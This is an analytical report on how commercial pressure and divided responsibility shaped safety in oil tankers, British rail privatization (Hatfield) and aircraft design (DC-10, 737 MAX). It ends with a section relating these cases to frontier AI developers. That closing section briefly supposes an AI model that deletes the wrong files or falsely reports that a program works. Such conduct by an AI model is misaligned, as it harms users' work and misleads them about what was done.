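Those inspections could fail, as they did when the French oil company Total approved the *Erika*. French judges held Total and the ship's operator responsible, although neither was the registered owner, and found that Total had been careless in its inspection. The judgment gave oil companies another reason to inspect carefully, since they could no longer count on the shipowner's separate company to take the blame.

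Compulsory insurance partly solves the problem of one-ship companies. Under an international treaty, tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have pollution insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. About 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage gets its liability cover from the International Group, a dozen mutual insurers that share the largest claims. Each insurer therefore has a reason to care whether the others insure dangerous ships.

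The treaty also caps the owner's share. For the *Erika*, that share was about €13 million, and a fund financed by oil importers brought the total available to about €185 million. An owner who saves money on repairs may therefore pass most of the cost of a large spill to others.

### The shadow fleet

All these controls depend on owners needing access to strict ports, reputable customers or mainstream insurance. Since Western countries restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, hundreds of tankers, known as the shadow fleet, have operated with little need for any of these three. *The Shadow Fleet* (Beefeater Fella, 2026) cites an IMO definition that covers ships engaged in illegal operations to get around sanctions, evade safety rules or avoid insurance costs.

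Many of the ships are old, and their ownership is hard to trace. Some have flown false flags, claiming a registration that the named country never granted or that a fraudulent registry issued. They still face port State control, since China and India also inspect foreign ships. But the Paris MoU suspended Russia's membership in 2022, and a tanker can load in Russia and sail past the rest of Europe without stopping. The Paris MoU warns that such ships may be substandard and that it cannot reach them through its normal inspections.

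The *Pablo*, a 26-year-old tanker, exploded off Malaysia in 2023, and three of its crew were lost. The ship had a record of carrying Iranian oil and no known insurance, and its registered owner was a one-ship company. It had already unloaded its cargo. If it had been full, the explosion might have caused a huge spill and could have left a coastal country with the entire cost.

Neither one accident nor, as with airlines, a few years without a disaster can show how safe the shadow fleet is. If the world's 7,000 tankers have two large spills a year, a fleet of 600 with three times the average risk would still have a 36% chance of going two years without one.

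European countries have begun to stop these ships at sea. A warship generally needs the flag State's permission to board a foreign ship on the high seas, but it can board a ship flying a false flag without permission because that ship has no valid nationality. The Maritime Executive's *CREA* reports that the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) found the crackdown was getting results. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) says the number of shadow tankers under false flags fell from 120 to 48 in about a year.

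Many owners responded by changing flags again. CREA counted 107 tankers that moved to the Russian registry between January 2025 and June 2026, most of them already under sanctions, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian* (2026). By September 2026, Russian-flagged ships carried 36% of the oil the shadow fleet delivered. A genuine flag gives each ship a government answerable for it, but it also makes boarding legally harder, and it does not make the ship call at strict ports or give it reliable insurance.

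Boarding a ship at sea is also a weaker check than inspecting it in port. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reported that on November 13, 2026, European Union forces boarded the sanctioned tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false and let it sail on. Stopping more ships could cause a military confrontation. Russian warships have begun escorting tankers, and The Maritime Executive's *Russia Warns Europe Against Interference With the Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister threatened to act against countries that interfere.

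The United States is trying to bring some ships back under normal controls. In October 2026 its energy secretary, Chris Wright, said Washington would move some tankers out of what he called "the bad-guy fleet" (Morizur, 2026, *Can a US-Approved Sale Clean a Shadow Fleet Tanker?*). To trade with Western companies, a new owner would again need proper insurance and would have to pass those companies' inspections.

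The shadow fleet shows how much the controls on other tankers depend on access to ports and customers. Sanctioned shadow tankers lost that access but stayed in business, carrying 67% of Russia's seaborne crude oil in September 2026. Because sanctions created the fleet, it does not show how ordinary price competition affects safety.

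## When safety work is divided among contractors: British rail privatization and the Hatfield crash

Between 1994 and 1997 the British government broke up the national rail operator, British Rail, and sold most of the parts. Andrew Evans, who studies transport risk at Imperial College London, put the number of parts at about 100 in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007). Separate companies now made safety decisions that one organization had made before, whereas a shipping group that puts each tanker in a separate company still manages them all together.

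### Where the competition was

Railtrack owned the track, the signals and most of the stations. It had no rival, because no one would build a second main line from London to Leeds. A regulator set what it could charge for access. The companies that dealt with Railtrack did compete. Train companies bid for franchises to run passenger services, and engineering firms bid for contracts to maintain and renew the track.

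Railtrack still had reasons to economize. It had private shareholders from 1996, and the regulator had set Railtrack's charges in 1995 for several years ahead, so the company could keep what it saved. The National Audit Office's *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network*, published six months before the Hatfield crash, found that the regulator had not agreed with Railtrack at the outset what work the company would do for the money. This made it hard for the regulator to tell whether Railtrack was looking after the network. But Railtrack was spending £1.7 billion a year on maintenance and renewal, more than the forecasts of 1995 and 1996, so it was not simply underfunding the railway.

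Railtrack also had to compensate train companies for delays it caused, so closing a line for repairs cost it money at once, while leaving a cracked rail in place cost it almost nothing until the rail broke.

### The rail at Hatfield

On October 17, 2000, an express train from London to Leeds was rounding a curve near Hatfield at 115 miles an hour when a rail broke into pieces beneath it. Four people died and more than 70 were hurt. The rail was full of cracks from rolling contact fatigue, which develops as heavily loaded wheels repeatedly pass over the same steel. These cracks can grow for a long time before the rail suddenly fails.

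This rail was already known to be in poor condition. The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) concluded that the railway should have replaced it or imposed a temporary speed limit. According to the prosecution, as reported by Railway Gazette, the need for a new rail had been known for 21 months. The new rail arrived in April 2000, but a dispute over when to stop trains for its installation left it lying beside the line for six months while trains continued to pass at full speed.

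Balfour Beatty, a large construction company, had a seven-year, £368 million contract to maintain the track. In the magazine Building, the barrister Tony Bingham described what the courts heard about the company's inspections.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Weekly visual check of every yard of track | An inspector admitted that his checks were useless |
| Manager's inspection every eight weeks | The gap grew to five and a half months, and the manager forged a record of one inspection |
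| Engineer's check every two years | It took place two months before the crash |
| Ultrasonic test for hidden cracks | The results indicated danger, but the staff who received them lacked the training to see it |

Railtrack was supposed to set the standards, arrange time on the track and check the contractor's work. The investigation board's recommendations suggest that this worked badly. The board said Railtrack needed a system that would let it see basic facts, such as the number of track defects, and keep that information when it changed contractors. It also said Railtrack needed a way to tell contractors about new safety standards without first negotiating a lengthy contract amendment. The board wanted clear rules on who should impose speed limits on worn track, and a review of contracts for any "perverse incentive" that could harm maintenance.

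Two months after the crash, a committee of MPs called Railtrack's supervision of safety procedures "totally inadequate", according to Public Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000). American investigators had found a similar failing in ValuJet's supervision of its maintenance contractors.

### Lost knowledge

Railtrack could not supervise the work well, partly because it no longer employed enough people who understood it. Kemp, an engineering professor, notes in the case study *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that British Rail's research center had studied rolling contact fatigue in the 1970s. After privatization, much of British Rail's engineering knowledge went to the contractors. The job description for the Railtrack manager responsible for quality standards in the region asked for excellent knowledge of railway engineering and safety, but the manager told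 investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety".

Kemp argues that the official inquiry focused too much on Balfour Beatty and too little on how the government had organized the industry. The cracks depended on the trains' weight and suspension, the shape of their wheels and the condition of the rail. Different companies now controlled these things, and no single organization was accountable for the safety of the whole railway. Engineers from each side had once met to work out a compromise, but strict commercial contracts now hindered this.

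Privatization does not explain everything, though. Kemp says that British Rail had never managed the contact between wheel and rail particularly well, and had never mentioned this kind of fatigue in its specifications for new trains. British Rail had also designed the express that crashed.

Competition for contracts may have contributed too. The track needed much more maintenance than the government had expected at privatization, or than Railtrack had budgeted for with Balfour Beatty, and a contractor on a tight budget has a reason to skimp on inspections. But a tight budget does not explain why a new rail lay on the ground for six months after delivery. The division of responsibility explains that delay better, because one company had to do the work and another had to find time for it. The same problem could arise between two companies that had never faced a competitor.

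### What the crash cost Railtrack

Railtrack did not know how many other rails were in the same state. It imposed 81 emergency speed limits within two days, according to Railway Gazette, and eventually more than 1,800. Trains across much of the country ran late for over a year, and train companies lost an estimated 19% of their revenue in the first year. The cost of repairs and compensation helped push Railtrack into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001. A year later Network Rail, a company that pays no dividends, took over the track.

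Laying the new rail would have cost a tiny fraction of this, so even a company that cared only about profit would have had reason to lay it if its managers had understood the risk. In the earlier examples, firms that cut safety usually saved money while others bore the harm. Railtrack bore enormous losses itself, which suggests that ignorance mattered at least as much as greed.

In 2003 prosecutors brought charges against five managers, Balfour Beatty and Network Rail, which had inherited Railtrack's liabilities. The judge threw out the manslaughter charges against Balfour Beatty and the managers in July 2005. Balfour Beatty then admitted breaking health and safety law. In September the jury convicted Network Rail of the same offense but acquitted all five managers. According to Railway Gazette, the jury accepted the defense's argument that the structure created at privatization was seriously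 flawed and that no individual was personally responsible.

The judge fined Network Rail £3.5 million and Balfour Beatty £10 million, calling the contractor's conduct "one of the worst examples of industrial negligence" he had seen in a high-risk industry. He also called the separation of the track's ownership from its maintenance "indefensible" (The Independent, *Balfour Beatty fined £10m for Hatfield disaster*). Balfour Beatty blamed a failure of the whole industry. In 2006 the Court of Appeal cut its fine to £7.5 million because it found the gap between the two fines too large (Taylor, 2006, *Company's rail crash fine reduced to £7.5m*).

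### The accident record

Hatfield convinced many people that privatization had made the railway dangerous. Evans tested this belief against British Rail's earlier safety trend, much as Rose did for American airlines. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans 2013) gives the results alongside a similar test for Japan, which privatized its national railway in 1987.

| Type of accident | Yearly change in the rate before privatization | Accidents expected afterward | Actual accidents |
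|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal collisions, derailments and overruns, Britain, 1994–2003 | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 |
| Other fatal accidents, such as trains striking people, Britain, 1994–2003 | −3.6% | 319 | 209 |
| All train accidents, Japan, 1987–2006 | −5.0% | 452 | 331 |

Evans considers the results strong evidence that privatization did not harm safety, but does not claim that it improved safety. The evidence is strong for the second row, where the fall is much too large to be chance. It is much less certain for the first row, which includes Hatfield. Given Evans's margin of error, privatization could have caused anything from about 12 fewer fatal train accidents over the decade to about 8 more.

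Collisions and derailments did kill more people than the trend implied, because a single crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31. Evans sees no reason to blame privatization for the severity of that crash.

A critic of privatization told BBC News that nobody can prove what British Rail would have achieved, and that better technology and public demand for safety might have sped up its progress. Evans replied that privatization could well have caused some accidents and prevented others, and suspected that private train companies were more safety-conscious than British Rail's operating divisions would have been.

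American railroads had always been mostly private, but in 1980 they too gained more commercial freedom. Savage's research, which Evans reviews, found that railroads short of money had neglected their track in the 1960s and that derailments from broken rails had risen sharply. Deregulation let the railroads set their own prices, which made them more profitable, and they invested more. Deaths fell, although stronger safety enforcement and federal money for road crossings also helped.

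### How the average could improve while the track got worse

Fatal accidents are a late and unreliable sign of worn track, because most broken rails kill nobody. Suppose one broken rail in 5,000 causes a fatal derailment. If the number of broken rails rises from 700 to 950 a year, the expected number of fatal derailments over ten years rises from 1.4 to 1.9. That increase would be too small to detect in Evans's comparison, even if it reflected serious neglect.

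An earlier warning sign was the number of broken rails, which rose sharply in 1998–99 and was still well above its old level a year later, according to The Independent. The rail regulator, Tom Winsor, warned Railtrack that it might be breaking the terms of its license, and commissioned a study from American researchers before the crash. The study, published in November 2000, found Railtrack "significantly worse" at removing defective rails than passenger railways elsewhere in Europe and in the United States, according to BBC News' *Railtrack criticised over broken rails* (2000).

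The regulator had seen the danger but had not yet forced Railtrack to deal with it. Meanwhile, the accidents that cause most railway deaths, such as trains striking people, had little to do with cracked rails and kept getting rarer.

### Southall, Ladbroke Grove and Potters Bar

Three other fatal crashes from these years often appear in the case against privatization, but they had different causes.

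At Southall in September 1997, an express passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Bring Back British Rail's *Rail Privatisation* (2015) notes that the express's system for warning drivers about signals was not working. The Independent's *Who on earth would want to run the trains after this?* blamed a botched reorganization of the maintenance depot after privatization. Both sources are hostile to privatization, but if the newspaper is right, the break-up of British Rail contributed to the crash.

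The Ladbroke Grove collision of October 1999 also began when a driver passed a red signal. Other drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years, and Railtrack had failed to solve the problem. Privatization is harder to blame for the driver's mistake. Evans found that passing a red signal was the most common known cause of fatal collisions and derailments in Europe, accounting for 61 of 167 between 1990 and 2010. Equipment that brakes a train automatically would have prevented both crashes, but it costs much more than the value usually placed on the lives it saves, and a unified public railway would also have had to decide whether to buy it.

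The Potters Bar crash is the most similar to Hatfield. In May 2002, a set of points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another, failed under a train, and seven people died. Jarvis, another contractor, maintained the points and suggested sabotage, which an inquiry found "highly unlikely", according to *Building*. Network Rail later admitted that the standards for installing and inspecting part of the points had been inadequate, and a court fined it £3 million (Prior, 2011, *Network Rail fined £3m over Potters Bar crash*).

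If privatization had caused all four crashes, British Rail would have had only five fatal train accidents in the same decade, less than half the number its trend predicted. It could have managed that only if safety had improved much faster than before or it had been lucky. British Rail also had disasters, including a 1988 collision at Clapham Junction that killed 35 people after an overworked technician made a wiring mistake.

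### Bringing maintenance back in-house

Network Rail took over track maintenance from the contractors. Network Rail (2005) described this as a change from "find and fix" to "predict and prevent", supported by new machines to measure track condition. Broken rails fell from 952 in 2000 to 68 in 2021/22, according to Hazell in the magazine *Rail Engineer*.

The change in structure cannot explain all of the improvement, because spending also rose. Kemp notes that Network Rail replaced and ground down worn rails more intensively than either Railtrack or British Rail had, which required heavy investment and a tripling of the railway's subsidy. Contractors might also have done better with that much money.

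Moving maintenance in-house put one company in charge, but it did not prevent another failure like the one at Potters Bar. In February 2007 a train derailed on faulty points at Grayrigg in northern England, killing one passenger. Network Rail's own staff had missed an inspection, and investigators found that the company had "an incomplete understanding" of how to design, maintain and inspect the part that failed, according to SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*.

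*Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) reports that Britain had no fatal train collisions, derailments or overruns for twelve calendar years after Grayrigg. Private companies ran most passenger trains throughout that time and still competed for franchises, so this competition was compatible with a very good safety record. The run ended in August 2020, when a train hit debris from a drain at Carmont in Scotland and three people died. A contractor had not built the drain as designed, and Network Rail had not noticed.

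The government is now reversing much of the privatization. A 2024 law provides for passenger train companies to return to public ownership, and a Railways Bill would create Great British Railways to run the track and most passenger trains. Ministers were still amending the bill in November 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Railways Bill veterans and service personnel amendment* (2026). Some private involvement will remain, since leasing companies own most of the trains. The Association of British Commuters' *The Railways Bill must secure public ownership of rolling stock* (2026) argues that the law should end private ownership of the trains too.

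The plan leaves safety regulation with the Office of Rail and Road, which is independent of the new body. Network Rail already maintains its own track, so the merger will change the arrangement that failed at Hatfield less than bringing maintenance in-house did. It will put track and trains under one management. Like British Rail, that management will have to weigh the delay from closing a line against the risk of leaving a worn rail in place.

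## When rivals race to launch: aircraft design from the DC-10 to the 737 MAX

An aircraft maker that delays a launch for safety work can lose customers to a rival, a risk Railtrack would not have faced if it closed a line to replace a rail. Airlines order in large batches and fly the same model for decades, so a maker that launches late can permanently lose billions of dollars in sales. Much of the cost of safety work therefore comes from the delay, as it would in a race to release an AI model.

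### The DC-10's cargo door

In the late 1960s McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed were developing very similar three-engine wide-body jets, while Boeing was already selling the larger 747. According to the FAA, people widely believed that the market could not support all three aircraft. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 entered service in August 1971, about eight months before Lockheed's L-1011.

The DC-10's cargo doors opened outward, so air pressure inside the aircraft would push them open if the latches failed. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a door blew off during certification tests in 1970. Airlines later reported that the electric latches were failing, and on May 30, 1972, McDonnell Douglas recommended thicker wiring. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) notes that airlines did not have to comply and American Airlines had not done so by June 12, when one of its DC-10s lost its rear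 cargo door over Windsor, Ontario. As air rushed out of the hold, the cabin floor partly collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it. The crew managed to land, and 11 of the 67 people aboard had minor injuries.

Within weeks, the NTSB asked the FAA for a lock that nobody could close unless its pins were in place, and for a way to protect the floor from a sudden loss of pressure (*Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98*, 1972).

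The FAA drafted a binding order, called an airworthiness directive, but never issued it. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the head of the FAA spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and they agreed that the company would instead send airlines service bulletins describing the changes. The FAA would not enforce these bulletins. Time called this "a gentleman's agreement".

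Convair built the fuselage for McDonnell Douglas. That month one of its engineers, Dan Applegate, warned his managers that more doors would open and that aircraft would be lost. Convair did not pass the warning on, partly because it might then have had to pay for the redesign. As at Hatfield, dividing the work between companies gave each a reason to leave the problem to the other.

On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris. This time the floor's collapse cut the cables to the tail, and the aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people aboard. Investigators found that the door lacked a support plate, one of the changes McDonnell Douglas had devised after Windsor, although the company's records listed the plate as installed. Three days after the crash, the FAA made the door changes compulsory. *Visit of FAA DC-10 Experts* (US Department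 of State, 1974), a cable from Ankara, reported that FAA officials now thought they should have required the changes from the start.

An earlier directive might not have saved this aircraft, because its records already listed the missing plate as fitted. But it would have given inspectors a reason to check that the plate was there. The French commission that investigated the crash recommended using directives whenever safety was at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

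Only circumstantial evidence suggests that the sales race led to the informal agreement. A public order would have publicized a flaw in the DC-10 while airlines were choosing between it and the L-1011, so McDonnell Douglas had a clear reason to avoid one. The FAA describes the rivalry as part of the background, but does not say that its administrator acted to protect the company's sales.

### Why Boeing updated the 737

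After Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, Boeing and Airbus were the only major makers of large airliners left. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was planning an entirely new aircraft for the end of the decade. James Albaugh, who ran its airliner business, told employees in January 2011 that he did not think Boeing would put new engines on the 737.

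The fullest account of what happened next is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. In spring 2011, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for more than a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing dropped its plan for an all-new aircraft and offered a 737 with new engines. In July, American ordered 260 jets from Airbus and committed to 200 from Boeing, half of them the new model, later named the 737 MAX.

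An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Manufacturers routinely update old designs, and doing so does not in itself mean cutting safety. But the new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots.

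Boeing also promised that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without training in a simulator, which would save airlines money. Its contract with Southwest Airlines cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more. If it bought them all, the requirement might have cost Boeing $391 million or more for this customer alone.

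### One sensor and two crashes

The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing employees came close to recognizing the danger on several occasions.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
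| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes four seconds. |
| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. |
| December 2015 | An employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. |
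| March 2016 | Managers gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing got FAA approval to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an employee raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues discounted them. |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAXs. It planned to fix the alert in 2020 and did not tell airlines. |

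On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next day, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

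As it had with the DC-10 after Windsor, the FAA responded to a warning by relying on the manufacturer to fix the problem. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software, although an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On March 10, 2019, MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13.

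Indonesian investigators also blamed Lion Air's maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency, and American investigators thought the Ethiopian report said too little about the pilots. These criticisms may explain why the crews did not recover, but not why one bad sensor could put an airliner into a dive.

### Delegated certification

The FAA does not have the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the maker's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. These employees often know the aircraft better than any government inspector, but Boeing pays and promotes them. A strict Boeing engineer therefore risked trouble with an employer, much as a strict garage in New York's emissions tests risked losing a customer.

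At least four of the Boeing employees with this authority knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share the documents that recorded the result. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with delegated authority, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

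Taking back the delegated work would not have solved everything. The committee also found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review concluded that the certification of MCAS complied with the regulations. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, so the system received less scrutiny than it needed.

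In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person who does delegated work, created penalties for managers who interfere with them, and made manufacturers disclose more about systems that can affect safety.

### What the documents show about motive

Boeing's records leave little doubt that schedule and cost influenced the MAX program. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The program's head, Keith Leverkuhn, told the committee that "the value of a day" was one of the program's mantras, though he also called the clock an "excitement generator" and said the work had to be thorough. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. A year later, managers rejected a backup method of calculating airspeed because of its cost and the possibility that it might lead to simulator training for pilots.

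The documents are less clear about why MCAS used one sensor. Critics infer that Boeing rushed the design, but the committee did not show that any manager knew MCAS could bring down an aircraft and kept it to save time. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said he relied on his engineers and did not know when he approved the 2016 change that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. His ignorance is evidence of poor management, but not of a deliberate decision to risk lives to save time.

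The link to training is much better documented, because the 2013 minutes record why Boeing played down MCAS. Telling airlines and regulators more about it might have led to simulator sessions for pilots, which would have made the MAX less attractive than Boeing had promised.

Boeing said it had expected pilots to treat a false activation of MCAS like a familiar fault in the tail's motor and switch off the motor's power, as the crew did on October 28. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the following year. The 2013 plan suggests that others at Boeing also wanted to keep attention away from MCAS.

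Some critics think Boeing's management mattered more than competition from Airbus. They argue that the merger with McDonnell Douglas put people in charge who cared more about finance than engineering. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, more than four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Boeing therefore had money for more testing, even though it was losing heavily on its 787.

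The 787 gives this view some support. After battery fires grounded it in 2013, the NTSB found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and weak FAA oversight, problems similar to those the committee later found on the MAX. Airbus competed for the same orders, and its A320neo had no comparable disaster, although Airbus started from a newer design with more room for large engines.

Rivalry and management probably explain different decisions. The threat from American explains why Boeing dropped its new aircraft within months, but not why it failed to reassess MCAS after making it more powerful in 2016. A finance-minded company should have wanted that work done, because Boeing's losses had reached nearly $19 billion by early 2020, about 49 times the largest possible penalty under the Southwest contract. Even if the penalty had been certain, avoiding it was not worth raising the risk of such a loss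 by more than about two percentage points. This calculation leaves out orders that Boeing might have lost to Airbus, but it suggests that managers badly misjudged the risk, as they did at Railtrack.

### Did the market punish the makers?

Airlines choose and pay for aircraft and understand them much better than passengers do, so market discipline should be stronger for aircraft makers than for airlines. Economists have tested this by measuring how share prices change after a crash, which they use to estimate how much future profit investors expect a company to lose. Rose reviewed the early studies.

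| Crashes | Whose shares | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DC-10 at Chicago, 1979 (273 deaths) | McDonnell Douglas | Fell about 10% in four days, and another 10% when the FAA grounded the DC-10 |
| DC-10 at Sioux City, 1989 | McDonnell Douglas | Fell 0.9% the next trading day, when the whole market fell 0.7% |
| 19 crashes in which aircraft faults played a part | The makers | Fell about 4% on average in five days |
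| 62 crashes with passengers aboard, 1962–85 | The airlines | Fell about 1.3% on average the next trading day |
| 34 crashes due to pilot error, 1964–87 | The airlines | Fell about 1.6% on average the next trading day |

The large fall in 1979 seems to have been an exception. It probably accounts for much of the 4% average, since crashes of Boeing and Lockheed aircraft had no statistically significant effect on their makers' shares. McDonnell Douglas's shares also partly recovered when investigators began to suspect the airline's maintenance. Another study of the same crash found that the total loss varied so much with the dates chosen that it could have been due to chance.

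Passengers did little to punish the makers for crashes. Passengers on 18 routes showed no consistent sign of avoiding the DC-10 in the six months after the Chicago crash. In the first two weeks after the Sioux City crash, about one in three people who would have booked a DC-10 flight chose another aircraft, but bookings were within 10% of normal after eight weeks.

Airlines paid somewhat more for their own crashes. After a crash caused by pilot error, an airline's insurance costs rose by about $10 million, between a third and a half of its average loss in share value. Before 1978, a crash had almost no effect on the airline's passenger numbers. After 1978, an airline that had a crash seemed to lose 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, though that estimate rests on 13 crashes and is barely statistically significant. Scheraga and Ornstein (1991), in *Market forces and airline safety*, also found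 large share-price movements after crashes, but attributed them to short-term trading and concluded that these movements gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

A single crash is weak evidence of carelessness, so a company's share price might fall only slightly after a crash even if the threat of losing customers keeps the company careful. But Rose notes that the 1979 losses may have reflected the FAA's grounding more than any damage to McDonnell Douglas's reputation.

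Boeing's experience with the MAX also suggests that most of the punishment came from regulators. Boeing's shares stood at $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash and at $440 nine days before the Ethiopian one, so the first crash had no lasting effect on the price. By December 2019, with the MAX grounded worldwide, they had fallen to $355. Most of the $19 billion came from the grounding, through compensation to airlines and the extra cost of building aircraft Boeing could not deliver. Boeing then lost money every year through 2024, about $36 billion in all, but the pandemic, a strike and problems with other aircraft caused much of that.

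Most customers stayed despite these huge losses. *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026) reported 4,870 unfilled orders for the MAX, which would take Boeing more than eight and a half years to build at 47 aircraft a month. An airline that canceled would have to join Airbus's queue, which is also years long, and retrain its 737 pilots. American could threaten to leave in 2011 because it was still choosing its future fleet, but an airline already waiting for MAXs in 2019 had much less choice. A duopoly can therefore put heavy pressure on a manufacturer before a sale and still protect it from losing dissatisfied customers afterward.

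### The door plug and the production limit

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, and the two seats next to the hole were empty. NTSB investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets, and that the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts meant to secure the plug. Nobody had made the required record of the work, so no inspector knew to check it.

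In 2025 the NTSB blamed the blowout on Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers, and also faulted the FAA's oversight. The failure was in manufacturing, not design. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the Renton factory, had told the head of the 737 program that pressure to keep up production was harming quality, and he later urged a temporary halt. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, the manager answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production. Pierson's warning came more than five years before the blowout, so it does not show that haste caused the missing bolts.

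After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAXs a month, which removed the reward for building them faster. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing has since moved toward 47, though a shortage of wings was holding it back (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*), and it aims for 52 in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). In November 2026 Boeing won approval to add a new assembly line in Everett to its production certificate, but it must still complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from that line or speed up production (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle as its 737 North Line*).

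Delegated approval has also partly returned. The FAA took over the final safety approval of each new MAX in 2019. In June 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years, and in September it let Boeing resume final approvals for some aircraft, with the company and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. That same month, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated authority to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time.

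The FAA certified the largest MAX, the 737-10, in 2026, six years after Boeing had once planned to introduce it. Boeing (2026) says that the program included nearly 1,000 test flights and that the aircraft has an improved system for measuring the angle of the wing to the air. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Canada expected to approve the aircraft within weeks, which would clear the first deliveries to the Canadian airline WestJet. Airbus sold many of its competing A321neos during the delay, but Boeing's customers still wanted the 737-10 when it was ready.

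## How far the record applies to frontier AI developers

The reward for launching first was one of several conditions that decided the industrial cases. AI developers share that condition with aircraft makers, but on some of the others they look more like shipowners or generic drug makers than like Boeing.

### What customers notice and who bears the harm

Customers quickly notice when an AI model is unreliable. A programmer whose AI assistant deletes the wrong files, or falsely reports that a program works, loses time and may try another company's model. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make models follow instructions and report their work honestly.

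Customers cannot judge the risk of a rare catastrophe from experience. Suppose one model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping someone build a biological weapon, and another has a 1-in-100 chance. In most years neither model does, so customers see no difference. Even customers who knew the odds might choose the riskier model if it did their work better, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

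For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought users and the general public were most exposed, and developers and governing bodies were most responsible for reducing the risks. They rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks. On average, they gave them a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if nobody took new precautions. That figure summarizes opinions and covers rivalry between countries as well as between companies.

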